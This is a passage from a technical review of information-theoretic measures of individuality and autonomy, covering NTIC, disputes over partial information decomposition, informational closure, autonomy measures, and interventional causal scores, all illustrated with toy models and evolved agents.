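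NTIC is harder to interpret. Krakauer and colleagues describe a high value as nature dominating nurture, because the system already holds information about its environment and need not obtain it through continuing interaction. In the own-memory setting, all the predictable information comes from the system's past, yet NTIC is zero. The persistent driver gives the highest value of the four settings, though the system inherits nothing. NTIC measures how much the system's information duplicates the environment's, and this overlap need not come from evolution or learning.

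A value of zero is also ambiguous. It can mean that there is neither shared nor synergistic information, as with own memory, or that there are equal amounts of both. Telling these cases apart requires a full decomposition, and researchers disagree about how to do one.

### Where the decompositions disagree

The equations impose only three independent conditions on four parts, so researchers have to define one part before they can calculate the other three.

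Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove limits on shared information for decompositions without negative parts. Shared information must be at least the larger of zero and A* − A, and at most the smaller of A* and I(S_n+1; E_n). The two limits are equal in all four settings, so the choice of definition makes no difference there, but they are far apart in many other systems.

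Williams and Beer defined shared information by comparing how much information each source gives about each possible outcome. Their measure takes the smaller amount for each outcome and averages these amounts over all outcomes.

Bertschinger and colleagues start instead from decisions. Suppose that someone must choose an action whose reward depends on an unknown outcome, and can look at only one of two sources first. A source has unique information if there is at least one such problem in which looking at it earns more on average than looking at the other source. Whether this is so depends only on how each source relates to the outcome, and not on how the sources relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that keeps those two relationships unchanged, and define the information unique to the system as the smallest value of its conditional mutual information:

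unique to the system = min over Q of I_Q(S_n+1; S_n | E_n)

Jost works through the method for a logical AND, where the output is 1 only if two independent fair inputs are both 1. Each input alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the output, and together they give 0.811. One can make the inputs identical without changing how each relates to the output. Both are then 0 half the time, and when both are 1, the output is 1 half the time. Identical inputs carry no unique information, so the measure gives 0.311 bits of shared information and 0.5 bits of synergistic information.

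In this example, the real inputs are independent, but the calculation replaces them with perfectly correlated ones. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that this substitution makes the measure overestimate shared information.

The best-known disagreement is about copying. Suppose that the system now holds one fair bit, the environment holds another, and the two are independent. The system's next state records both. Williams and Beer's measure reports 1 bit of shared information, because each source gives exactly 1 bit about every possible record. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues reports no shared information and 1 unique bit for each source. These are the two ends of the permitted range:

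| Measure | Unique to the system | Unique to the environment | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both measures, A*, A and nC are all 1 bit and NTIC is zero. But one decomposition describes an individual that has no memory of its own and relies heavily on regulation, while the other describes one with a private memory and a sensor that work separately.

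Most people will prefer the second description, since the two bits are independent. Critics of Williams and Beer turned this intuition into the identity property, which requires the information that two sources share about a copy of both to equal their mutual information. For independent sources, the mutual information is zero. *On extractable shared information* (2017) describes a game-theoretic argument that even independent variables can share some information, but adds that 1 bit is still too much.

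A newer measure, which Matthias and colleagues discuss, gives an amount in between, based on what two observers both know. Suppose both bits are 0, and one observer sees only the system's bit while the other sees only the environment's. Each knows that at least one of the bits is 0. This shared knowledge rules out one of the four possible records and raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.

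The same reasoning can give negative amounts. In a noise-free version of the stay-or-switch setting, the observers' shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true outcome from 1/2 to 1/3, so the measure gives −0.585 bits of shared information. It also gives 0.415 bits of synergy. Shared information minus synergy is −1 bit, which equals A* − A, so the identity for NTIC holds even here.

Measures of shared and unique information also give different results in the two-unit model. If alpha and beta are both 1 and the environment is random, A* is 0.175 bits and A is 0.260 bits. The system and the environment are related to the next state in the same way, so Williams and Beer's measure and that of Bertschinger and colleagues both give 0.175 bits of shared information and no unique information. Another family of measures counts information as shared only if some variable can be determined exactly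 from either source alone. The system and the environment are independent here and have no such variable in common, so these measures give no shared information and 0.175 bits of unique information for each source.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes a case where measures divide in the same way, and argues that a good measure should give some of each kind of information. The choice of measure affects how one interprets the parameter sweeps. Krakauer and colleagues say that without gamma, and at high alpha and beta, the two individuality scores represent information unique to the system. But when alpha equals beta, the unique information is zero under a measure that three of the same researchers helped develop.

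### Whether the dispute can be settled

No experiment has decided between the measures. *Shared Information* (2012) notes that there is no known experimental way to extract shared information, so nobody can check the amount. Researchers have instead argued about which properties a measure should have. Liardi and colleagues compare 19 measures on 20 properties and find no consensus on the best one. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues has the most properties, with 16, but works only for two sources.

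Some of the disagreement cannot be removed by finding a better formula, because the properties people want are incompatible. Matthias and colleagues proved this for three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.
- Information about a composite outcome is the sum of the information about its first component and the information about the second once the first is known (the target chain rule).

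The proof needs only two independent fair bits, which can stand for a system and its environment. Suppose the system's next state records its own present bit and whether the two bits match. One can add up the shared information in either order.

The amount of shared information depends on the order in which the record's components are taken. If the system's bit comes first, the sources share no information about it, because the environment carries none. Once that bit is known, the system provides no further information about the match, so again nothing is shared and the total is 0 bits. If the match comes first, neither source alone provides any information about it, so nothing is shared at that step. But once the match is known, either bit determines the other, so both sources provide the system's bit and the total is 1 bit.

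Liardi and colleagues reach a similar result. They find that with two sources, the target chain rule is the only one of their 20 properties that must be dropped to keep Williams and Beer's original axioms. No existing measure has all of the other 19, so either such a measure has yet to be found or there are further conflicts that nobody has noticed.

The chain rule matters for individuality because a system's next state usually has several components, such as organs or workers. Without it, an analyst cannot calculate the information shared about each component in turn and add up the results. A*, A and nC do not have this problem because they use ordinary mutual information, which obeys the chain rule.

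The difficulties are worse with three or more sources. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that the parts can add up to more than the total. In the standard example, the sources are two independent fair bits and a third bit that records whether they differ, and the outcome copies all three. The outcome contains only 2 bits of information, because any two of its components determine the third. But each component is available either from its own source or from the other two together, and the decomposition counts three parts of 1 bit each, for a total of 3 bits.

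In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) trace the problem to the standard list of parts, which classifies information by the groups of sources that can supply it. They construct two systems whose parts are identical but whose total information differs. No choice of axioms can fix this, because the list leaves out how the parts are related.

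The individuality scores use only two sources, so these three-source results do not apply to them directly. The results would apply if someone divided the environment into, say, food supply and temperature, and asked what each shares with the system.

An analyst who still wants a decomposition has to choose a measure that suits the question. Liardi and colleagues consider the case where the sources are the past states of two parts of a system and the target is their joint future. They suggest that if the parts are independent, one could reasonably expect only unique information, which rules out Williams and Beer's measure. They also recommend a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities when the data are noisy. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure meets both conditions and is a sensible default for one system and one environment. With any conclusion that depends on it, the analyst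 should still report the permitted range for shared information, which can be calculated from the four entropies alone.

In 2020, Krakauer and colleagues called the choice of decomposition disputed and used the four parts only to support their intuitions. The later impossibility results do not invalidate their scores, but they weaken the description of those scores as measures of memory, adaptation and regulation, because the amount of each depends on a definition that cannot be derived from the data.

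### Is environmental determination a kind of individuality?

Bourrat argues that nC does not measure individuality. On the definition that Krakauer and colleagues start from, an individual carries its own information into the future, so its individuality depends only on how the system relates to itself over time, whereas nC relates the system to its environment. A low nC does not identify individuals either, because both clear individuals and clear non-individuals can have one. In the two-unit model, nC is zero both for the own-memory system and for a system with no couplings, whose state is drawn at random at each step, independently of its earlier states.

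Bourrat considers a more charitable reading, in which the three scores are partial measures of a single concept. The 2020 paper does not fit this reading well, since it assigns a separate type of individual to each score and gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

Krakauer and colleagues' account of nC is also questionable. They maximize A* to find organisms and A to find colonies, but they explain nC mainly by its minimum, where the individual becomes insensitive to its environment and is neither organismal nor colonial. In the own-memory setting, nC is at its minimum, yet A* and A are both 0.473 bits.

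The main reason to treat nC as a kind of individuality is that it might detect things the other scores miss. Krakauer and colleagues hope to use it to detect structures such as vortices, which form quickly in surroundings that have existed for much longer. The results for the two driver settings suggest that it is badly suited to this. nC is highest with the random driver, where the system's current state does not help predict its next state and no form persists. With the persistent driver, where a form does persist, nC falls to 0.234 bits, and it falls further to 0.132 bits when a stronger coupling makes the system follow its surroundings more closely. A vortex maintained almost perfectly by its surroundings would have an nC close to zero.

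A better sign of such a structure is a high A* with an A close to zero. The system's state then persists, but the environment already contains all the information needed to predict it. Bourrat would not count it as an individual either, because a system that its environment rebuilds at each step plays no part in causing its own future. Someone willing to count hurricanes as individuals can disagree, and can use this combination to find them without treating nC as a third kind of individuality.

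nC is still worth reporting because, together with A*, it accounts for all the information about the system's next state. Leaving it out would hide how much of the predictable future depends on the surroundings. Bourrat also regards nC as a useful measure of sensitivity to the environment. If two systems have the same degree of individuality but different values of nC, that difference may help show how readily each would change under new conditions, which is relevant to their capacity to evolve.

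nC is ambiguous even as a measure of sensitivity, because a sealed box and an animal that anticipates every change in its surroundings would both score zero.

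## Measuring autonomy and informational closure

A system can score well on self-prediction without contributing anything, as it does under the persistent driver. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost developed two measures that help with this problem. Their closure measure (2006) is the information that the environment adds to the system's self-prediction. Their autonomy measure (2008) is the information that the system adds to a prediction of its own future based on the environment's history.

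### Trivial and non-trivial closure

The 2006 paper took the idea of closure from systems theory. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains that, loosely, a system is closed if one can describe it without referring to its environment. In information terms, this condition is nC = 0.

The environmental influence, I(S_n+1; E_n), distinguishes the sealed box from the animal that anticipates every change. If it is also zero, the closure is trivial because the system is independent of its surroundings. If it is positive, the closure is non-trivial because the system's present state already contains all the information the environment could provide about its next state.

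The own-memory unit in a random environment is trivially closed, since both quantities are zero. For a non-trivial example, suppose a lamp switches between red and green every second, and a detector displays the colour the lamp had one second earlier. If the data cover both colours equally, the lamp's present colour gives 1 bit about the next display. But the display always shows the opposite of the lamp's present colour, so the present display is enough to predict the next one. The lamp therefore adds no further information, and nC is zero.

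The detector still takes in light at every step. Krakauer and colleagues stress that closure requires only that the system's state predict all outside influences, not that the system be causally independent of them. A clock that alternates in step with the lamp, without sensing it, would produce the same data. The two would differ only if someone jammed the lamp on red, because the detector would then stop alternating while the clock continued.

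Non-trivial closure also requires enough internal states. If the lamp repeats the pattern red, red, green, the display after a red one is equally likely to be red or green. The display is red two-thirds of the time, so nC rises to 0.667 bits. A three-state device that tracks its place in the pattern is closed again, and the lamp's place gives 1.585 bits about the device's next state.

An analyst who cannot measure the environment can sometimes still rule out closure. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues split nC into two parts. The first is what the system's previous state adds to a prediction based on its present state. The second is what the environment adds once both states are known. Neither part can be negative, so nC is at least as large as the first part, which involves only the system. If the first part is above zero, the system is not closed. Under the persistent driver,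 the previous state adds 0.07 bits, which is enough to rule out closure, although nC is 0.234 bits. The test cannot confirm closure. Under the random driver, the system's earlier states add nothing, yet nC is 0.473 bits.

### Why one number is not enough

The difference between the two quantities, I(S_n+1; E_n) − nC, is another way to write NTIC. Bertschinger and his co-authors hoped NTIC would capture modelling in an abstract sense, without anyone having to find an explicit model inside the system. Biehl and Kanai tested this on a system that definitely models its surroundings. It uses Bayes' rule to learn the probabilities of a random source, which here only requires counting how often each outcome has occurred.

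They calculated NTIC from the whole record of observations and found that it equals the entropy of the count minus the entropy of a single observation. For a fair coin, this gives 0 bits after one toss, 0.5 after two and about 3.37 after a hundred, and it grows without limit. NTIC therefore passes the test, but the counter never becomes closed, because no count helps to predict the next toss and every toss brings in 1 new bit. A system can have a high NTIC because it has stored a lot of information about its environment, even though the environment still affects it as much as ever.

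A value near zero doesn't establish closure either. Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, tracked 105 cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled swimmer, as they divided in tiny chambers. They treated one cell's kinetic energy as the system and the average kinetic energy of the other cells as the environment. They call a cell "information-closed" if its motion correlates with that of the others but its NTIC is no higher than chance. By this criterion, 1% of cells were closed early in their life cycle, 27% in the middle and 13% at the end.

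But NTIC is zero whenever nC equals I(S_n+1; E_n), however large both are. Under the random driver, for example, NTIC is zero although all the predictable information comes from the environment. The label also depends on a cell failing a significance test. The test's thresholds were 0.022 to 0.048 bits, and the average NTIC in the middle phase was only about 0.03 bits. Ikegami and colleagues did find that these cells moved less like their parents than "coupled" cells did (corrected p = 0.041). To link this difference to closure in the original sense, they would need to report nC.

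### Autonomy given the environment's history

The autonomy measure starts with everything an observer could predict from the environment, past and present, and adds the system's present state:

A_m = I(S_n+1; S_n | E_n, E_n−1, …, E_n−m)

With m = 0, this is the colonial score. The environment's earlier states matter because a system can store what the environment did and use it later. Suppose the environment is a new coin toss at each step and the system has two cells. The first copies the toss, and the second copies the first cell's previous value. An observer who knows only the present toss can predict the first cell's next value but not the second's. The system's present state determines the second cell's next value, so the colonial score is 1 bit. That bit is the previous toss, so the system adds nothing for an observer who remembers that toss, and A₁ is zero.

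The coin counter is a more extreme case. After a hundred tosses from a known starting count, it has a colonial score of 4.36 bits but zero autonomy given the full history, because anyone with a record of the tosses could work out the count. The own-memory unit keeps its 0.473 bits however much history the observer has, because its value depends on its own random flips and not on anything outside.

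The same reasoning applies to any deterministic system with a known starting state. Its inputs determine its present state, so its autonomy given the complete input history is zero, no matter how sophisticated the system is. The score can be above zero only if the system has internal noise or its starting state is uncertain.

### When the system acts on its surroundings

The Leipzig group intended this measure for systems that cannot influence their environment. Their published paper, *Autonomy*, adds the condition that the environment must not interact synergistically with the system. In the stay-or-switch setting, for instance, the measure gives 0.473 bits, but this information cannot be attributed to either the system or the environment alone.

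The first condition fails if the own-memory unit's environment is replaced by a camera that stores the unit's previous value. The unit works as before, but an observer can now partly predict it from the camera's record alone. The autonomy score falls from 0.473 to 0.214 bits, and a longer record makes no difference. If the unit never flipped by chance, its autonomy would be zero, even though it alone determined its state.

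| System | A* | A₀ (present environment only) | A_m with full history | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0 |
| Two-cell delay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin counter after 100 tosses | 3.37 | 4.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Own memory with a camera | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0 |

The camera also gives the unit an NTIC of 0.259 bits. The usual interpretation would be that the unit has modelled its environment, but this value comes from the camera in the environment recording the unit.

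*Autonomy* recommends A* for a system that fully controls its environment. For systems that both affect their surroundings and respond to them, as most organisms do, it uses its interventional measure.

### A comparison on evolved networks

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) contains the most extensive comparison of these measures, using simulated agents controlled by "Markov Brains", small networks of on-off units. Mutation and selection determined both the connections and the logical rule each unit followed. Each network had up to four hidden units between its four or five sensors and three motor units, and all the units were deterministic.

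The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. They gained points for each location they visited along the path and for finishing early, and lost a quarter of a point for each step off it. In the first task, the two symbols always had the same meanings. In the second, their meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent had to discover and remember them. The third task also randomized the meanings but used four symbols.

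Albantakis ran 50 independent evolutions for each task and took one agent from the end of each run. The runs lasted 50,000 generations for the first task and 150,000 for the others. The analysis covered the 97 agents that completed every training path (50 from the first task, 31 from the second and 16 from the third). All 97 also completed two new paths, so they performed similarly well, but their wiring differed. Agents from the first task used 1.9 hidden units on average, and those from the other two used 3.4. Some networks had loops between hidden units, and others had only loops from a unit back to itself.

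Albantakis sorted the measures into three groups. Self-determination is how far a system determines its own states, closure is how far it forms a unit separate from its environment, and agency is how far its actions have internal causes. The sensors represented the environment, and the history covered their last four readings. The closure group included Φ, a measure from the integrated information theory of consciousness, which estimates how far the parts of a system constrain one another as an irreducible whole.

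| Aspect | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Autonomy given four sensor readings | About 0 bits in the first task and 1 bit in the other two, with little variation within a task |
| Self-determination | A* | Different averages in all three tasks; highest in networks with loops between units |
| Self-determination | Interventional autonomy | Higher in the two memory tasks, but with wide variation within each task |
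| Closure | nC and NTIC | Little difference between tasks |
| Closure | Φ | Zero without loops between units; highest among second-task networks with loops |
| Agency | Share of the direct causes of motor outputs that lie in hidden units | Wide variation within every task; no correlation with the other autonomy measures |

The history-conditioned score mainly reflected what the task required. The extra bit in the second task probably represents the remembered meaning of the symbols. With four symbols, the successful agents apparently remembered no more, since none used both of the sensors needed to tell all four apart and two used neither. Across all the agents, the score correlated with A* at 0.85 and with its own interventional version at 0.70, but it hardly varied within a task, so these correlations mostly reflect differences between tasks.

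A* also had a weakness, because in these deterministic networks its correlation with the system's entropy was 0.99. It therefore ranked the agents almost exactly by how much their activity varied. The interventional scores were higher than the observed ones, partly because an agent following a path visits only some of the states its network could enter.

The clearest disagreement involved closure, as Albantakis found no clear correlation between Φ and either nC or NTIC. Φ depends on how a network's parts affect one another, while nC and NTIC depend on what crosses its boundary. Two unconnected modules inside one boundary could score as well on informational closure as a single integrated network, so closure alone cannot show that a system is one individual and not two. Agency also differed from both interventional autonomy and Φ. One network from the first task had low interventional autonomy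 and a Φ of zero, but its hidden units contributed a lot to its actions. Another had intermediate interventional autonomy and Φ, but its hidden units contributed little.

Albantakis concludes that how a system works matters for its autonomy, and that two systems with identical behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. This conclusion favours the causal measures, but the experiment alone cannot establish it, because there was no independent ranking of the agents by autonomy to compare the measures with. Someone who wants to know whether an agent depends on memory could prefer the history-conditioned score because it gave similar results for agents with different wiring.

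A more serious problem is that the extra bit probably depends on stopping at four readings. Albantakis notes that it might fall to zero with a longer history, since the agents first got the information through their sensors. The value of m therefore determines how old a memory must be to count as the system's own. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings. The agents also chose where to move, which affected what they sensed next, so the setting violated the measure's first condition.

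### Autonomy during training

In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) tracked the scores as agents learned by trial and error. In one experiment, a neural network with a memory had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. At the end of each run through the pattern, the next run was randomly set to be visible or hidden. The researchers trained 30 networks at each of 11 probabilities of hiding the next run, from 0 to 1.

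The agent could not influence the pattern, so the colonial score was appropriate. This score made up a small share of the total information when the pattern was hidden half the time or less, and most of the total when the pattern was hidden more often. The share is more informative than the raw score, which fell because the total fell. When the pattern was usually hidden, networks with more information unique to their memory coped better when the researchers falsified a fifth of the visible symbols. The estimates at each stage came from only 600 time steps, with the memory reduced to 15 levels, so the trends are more reliable than the exact values.

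In the second experiment, an agent collected food that appeared in the corners of a five-by-five grid. The agent could affect this environment because food disappeared when the agent reached it. Ingel and colleagues first considered using the agent's location as its state, but found the results hard to interpret and instead used the corners it was heading for. NTIC rose with training, while both autonomy scores fell towards the end. When food rarely disappeared on its own, the best policy was always to go after it, and the information unique to the agent fell to zero. A successful agent can therefore be less autonomous than one still exploring, so these scores are a poor measure of competence.

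### Granger autonomy

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a measure that is easier to calculate, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). Granger causality treats one variable as a cause of another if its past improves a regression that predicts the other. Seth applied the same idea to a variable's own past. The analyst predicts the system from the environment's past alone, adds the system's past, and compares the variance of the errors:

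G-autonomy = ln (error variance without the system's past / error variance with it)

In a simulated population of predators and prey, Seth found that evolutionary adaptation increased this score.

G-autonomy is closely related to history-conditioned autonomy. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved that Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy for jointly normal variables. Transfer entropy is the flow that nC measures, extended to longer histories. The same algebra applies to G-autonomy. For example, if adding the system's past halves the error variance, that past provides half a bit of information.

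Regression works directly on continuous measurements and needs less data than estimating a full table of probabilities, but its usual linear form misses synergy. In the stay-or-switch setting, neither the system's past nor the environment's improves a linear prediction, so G-autonomy is zero while the colonial score is 0.473 bits. G-autonomy also conditions on the environment's past, so it is too low for a system that leaves traces in its surroundings.

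### Choosing which to report

Closure is the right measure for testing whether a proposed boundary leaves out something needed to predict the system. Analysts should report both nC and I(S_n+1; E_n), not only their difference. Autonomy is the right measure of the system's own contribution, but which version to use depends on the direction of influence between system and environment. A useful first check is to calculate both nC and the flow from system to environment, I(E_n+1; S_n | E_n).

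If information flows only from the environment to the system, the analyst should report A_m and plot it against m to show how much of the score comes from old inputs. If it flows only from the system to the environment, as with the camera, A* is the better choice. If it flows both ways, the analyst should report nC, A* and A_m together, and avoid calling A* or A_m "autonomy" until an intervention has shown what causes the correlations. If A_m exceeds A*, that is a sign of synergy, and the analyst should mention it whichever way the information flows.

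Both flows can also be zero. If I(S_n+1; E_n) is zero too, the system is isolated and A* is enough. If I(S_n+1; E_n) is high, the system and its environment are synchronized, like the lamp and the detector, and further observation cannot show which one drives the other.

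## Testing whether the system causes its own future

In the two-unit model with the persistent driver, the system has no memory, yet its organismal score is 0.239 bits. The system repeats its value 78% of the time, but if someone set it to a random value before each update, its next value would match that value only half the time.

Bourrat makes this a general objection to A*. If the environment determines both the system's present state and its next one, the two states correlate even though the first does not cause the second. Bourrat takes the claim that individuals "propagate" information to mean that a system's earlier states must help cause its later ones. The 0.239 bits do improve prediction, so the objection doesn't matter for forecasting, but it matters to anyone who takes the score to mean that changing the system now would change it later.

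### Setting the state from outside

Bourrat's remedy uses the account of causation that Pearl and Woodward developed, in which one variable causes another if changing the first from outside changes the second. The causal score is

Â = I(S_n+1; Ŝ_n)

where the hat means that someone has set the system's present state independently of its usual causes. Observation and intervention give different probabilities for the next state s′:

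observed: P(s′ | s) = Σ P(e | s) × φ(e, s; s′)

set: P(s′ | ŝ) = Σ P(e) × φ(e, s; s′)

Both sums run over the environment's states e, and φ is the model's table of probabilities for the system's next state. Under the persistent driver, an observer who finds the system at +1 can infer that the environment is also at +1 with probability 0.867. Setting the system to +1 gives an experimenter no information about the environment. The system's next value is then equally likely to be +1 or −1 whichever value the experimenter chose, so Â is zero. For the own-memory unit, Â remains 0.473 bits.

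Calculating mutual information also requires choosing how often to set each state. Bourrat allows equal frequencies, the system's natural frequencies or a "normal" range, depending on the purpose. Suppose a cell is dormant 1% of the time and active otherwise. Â for this variable can be at most the entropy of the set states, which is 0.08 bits with natural frequencies and 1 bit with equal frequencies.

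Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe the same choice as one between actual and potential influence. Using natural frequencies measures how much the variation that occurs affects the outcome, while using the frequencies that maximize the score measures the strongest effect the mechanism could have. Janzing and colleagues prefer natural frequencies, partly because the effects of rare states are hard to estimate from sparse data. An analyst who wants to know what a system could do in an emergency might reasonably prefer the maximizing frequencies.

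### Does the causal score reduce to the colonial score?

Â can differ from the colonial score A, although Bourrat argues that the two are equal in the original model of Krakauer and colleagues because the environment's present state is the only thing to adjust for. If they were always equal, an analyst could find Â by computing A, without intervening. Both scores are zero for the persistent driver and 0.473 bits for own memory, but they differ in two simple cases that neither Bourrat nor Krakauer and colleagues work through.

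In the first example, the stay-or-switch signal, the environment decides whether the system tends to keep or reverse its value, and A is 0.473 bits. Suppose an experimenter sets the system to +1 and leaves the random environment alone. The probability that the next value is +1 is 0.881 half the time and 0.119 the other half, which averages to 0.5. Setting the system to −1 gives the same average, so Â is zero.

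In the second case, the system holds one bit and never changes it, while the environment copies the system at every step. The system starts at +1 in half the runs and at −1 in the other half. After the first step, the environment always matches the system, so an observer who has seen the environment learns nothing more from the system, and A is zero. But the environment has no effect on the system. If an experimenter sets the system to either value, it stays there, so Â is 1 bit.

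Bourrat is right that the environment is the common cause to adjust for, but the adjustment applies to probabilities, not bits. Â averages the probabilities over the environment's states and then computes the information, whereas A computes the information for each environmental state and then averages the results. A also uses the range of system states that occur with each environmental state, and only one occurs if the system copies the environment perfectly.

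| System | A* | A | Â | Â with the environment also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| Persistent driver | 0.239 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay-or-switch signal | 0 | 0.473 | 0 | 0.473 |
| Own memory with a camera | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| Permanent bit with a perfect copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In these figures, each state is set at its natural frequency. A* equals Â in every row except the persistent driver. They must be equal whenever the system and environment are independent at the present step, or when the environment has no effect on the system. Replacing A* with A therefore corrects the error Bourrat identified, but introduces errors in cases where A* was right.

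### What fixing the environment changes

For the last column, the experimenter sets both the system and the environment, computes the information for each value of the environment, and averages the results. Under the stay-or-switch signal, setting the system's present value steers its next value fairly reliably if the environment is held at +1, but not at all if the experimenter can neither see nor control the environment. A large gap between the last two columns means that the system's influence on its future depends on its environment, which an analyst who reports only one of the two will miss.

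Conditioning on the environment can also remove a real effect of the system on its own future. Bourrat considers a time step long enough for the system and environment to affect each other within it. One part of the environment, Ea, affects the system during the step. The system affects another part, Eb, which then affects the system's next state. Conditioning on the whole environment blocks this indirect effect, so the analyst should condition only on Ea.

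As an extreme example, a person with no memory writes today's plan in a notebook and reads it tomorrow. If the two possible plans are equally common, changing today's plan before the person writes it down changes tomorrow's, and Â is 1 bit. Conditioning on the notebook's contents, or fixing them, gives zero. The weather might also affect today's plan, and the adjustment should include it because the plan doesn't affect the weather.

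Whether the route through the notebook counts as the person's own influence depends on the question. Bourrat includes it, but an analyst interested only in what the person carries internally would hold the notebook fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) warns that fixing variables does not measure the "natural" direct and indirect effects that Pearl defined. Pearl's direct effect requires the notebook to keep the contents it would have had if nobody had changed the plan. Â minus the fixed-environment score is therefore not necessarily the notebook's share.

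### Information flow

The fixed-environment score is an example of information flow, a measure that Ay and Polani defined in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (preprint 2006, journal version 2008). Ay later co-wrote the 2020 paper on individuality, and Bourrat finds it surprising that the 2020 paper did not build on the earlier work.

Ay and Polani compare the problem to tracing water in a river. A hydrologist adds a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and sees where it turns up. One could similarly inject random noise into one part of a system and look for it elsewhere. But flows of information do not add up as flows of water do, so the injected noise does not directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system. They calculate that flow from the mechanisms instead. With a as the source's state, b as the receiver's, and c as the state of any variables the experimenter fixes,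 the flow is

Σ P(c) P(a | ĉ) P(b | â, ĉ) log₂ [P(b | â, ĉ) / Σ P(a′ | ĉ) P(b | â′, ĉ)]

The outer sum runs over a, b and c, and the inner sum runs over every possible source state a′. This is the formula for conditional mutual information, except that the conditions are set rather than observed. If nothing is fixed, and the source is the system's present state and the receiver is its next state, the result is Â with natural frequencies.

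An example from Ay and Polani shows how much causal influence observational data can miss. Two units each copy the same fair bit, and a third unit copies the first. The first and third units have no mutual information given the second, but the information flow from the first to the third is 1 bit. They then change the third unit so that it tosses a coin whenever the first two differ. The first two never differ in normal operation, so the observed data stay the same, but the flow falls to 0.31 bits.

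In another example, a system and its environment always hold opposite values, and both values alternate. Each may be copying the other, or each may be reversing its own value without any contact. The observations are identical in both cases, with A* at 1 bit and both A and nC at zero. However, Â is zero if they copy each other, because the system's value passes to the environment, and 1 bit if each reverses its own value. The same approach can help tell apart copies of an individual whose records look alike.

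*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that information flow does not generally obey the chain rule, and proposes an alternative that does. Without the chain rule, an analyst cannot divide a total between system and environment the way A* and nC do.

Janzing and colleagues object that information flow can be zero even when a causal link exists. In their example, Z is a fair bit, X is a perfect copy of Z, and Y is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 otherwise, so Y is always 0. If X is set to either value while Z varies, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the flow from X to Y is zero. Fixing Z also fixes X, so the flow is zero again. Yet Y would not always be 0 if the link from X to Y were cut.

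They propose cutting the link and feeding the receiving end random values at the sender's usual frequencies. The score is the difference, in bits, between the original probabilities and the new ones, which is 1 bit in the example. They compare this to testing a vaccine by giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for them. For the five systems in the table, cutting the link from the system's present state to its next state gives the same values as the last column.

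### Scrambling what the system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information, which separated food-storing birds from rocks and hurricanes, also relies on an intervention. The intervention scrambles which system is paired with which environment, and the measure compares the system's "viability", defined as minus its entropy at a later time, with and without the scramble.

A full scramble shows how much the correlations affect viability but not which of them do. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also try partial scrambles, which make some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system. They look for the scramble that removes the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is semantic, because removing any more would change viability.

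They test this on a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be at any location, and the agent starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. At each step the agent moves towards the food, and it eats once the food is at most one location away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a disordered "death" state that it almost never leaves.

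After five steps, scrambling all the agent's knowledge reduces its viability by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit it knew. But food at any of the three middle locations is within reach, so the agent needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, in the middle or at the far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so distinguishing them takes 1.37 bits, and about 40% of what the agent knows makes no difference to its survival.

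In another version, the agent moves away from the food, so its knowledge has negative value. The amount of semantic information still cannot be negative, because it includes every bit that affects viability, whether that bit helps or harms the agent. A second measure involves scrambling information that the system acquires during the run, such as a bacterium's repeated readings of a chemical gradient.

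Â measures whether the system's present affects its future, while semantic information measures whether the system's correlations with its surroundings help or harm its persistence, so the two can give different results. The own-memory unit has an Â of 0.473 bits, but its semantic information is zero because its state is independent of its random environment, which leaves no correlation to scramble. The permanent bit with a perfect copy shares 1 bit with its environment, but its semantic information is also zero, because the system does not depend on the copy and scrambling the correlation changes nothing.

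The definition of viability also matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They suggest using the probability that the system stays within a specified set of viable states, but often nobody can list those states.

### Measuring exchange in both directions

In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) extended intervention to influences across the boundary. They worked mainly with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule numbered from 0 to 255 gives each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours.

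The experimenter flips one cell or leaves it alone, with equal probability. Because the simulation is deterministic, another cell either differs between the two versions, and so carries 1 bit about the flip, or is the same in both and carries none. Averages of these results give a profile with three scores:

- **Outward**: how often a flip inside the system changes environment cells that it could have reached by then.
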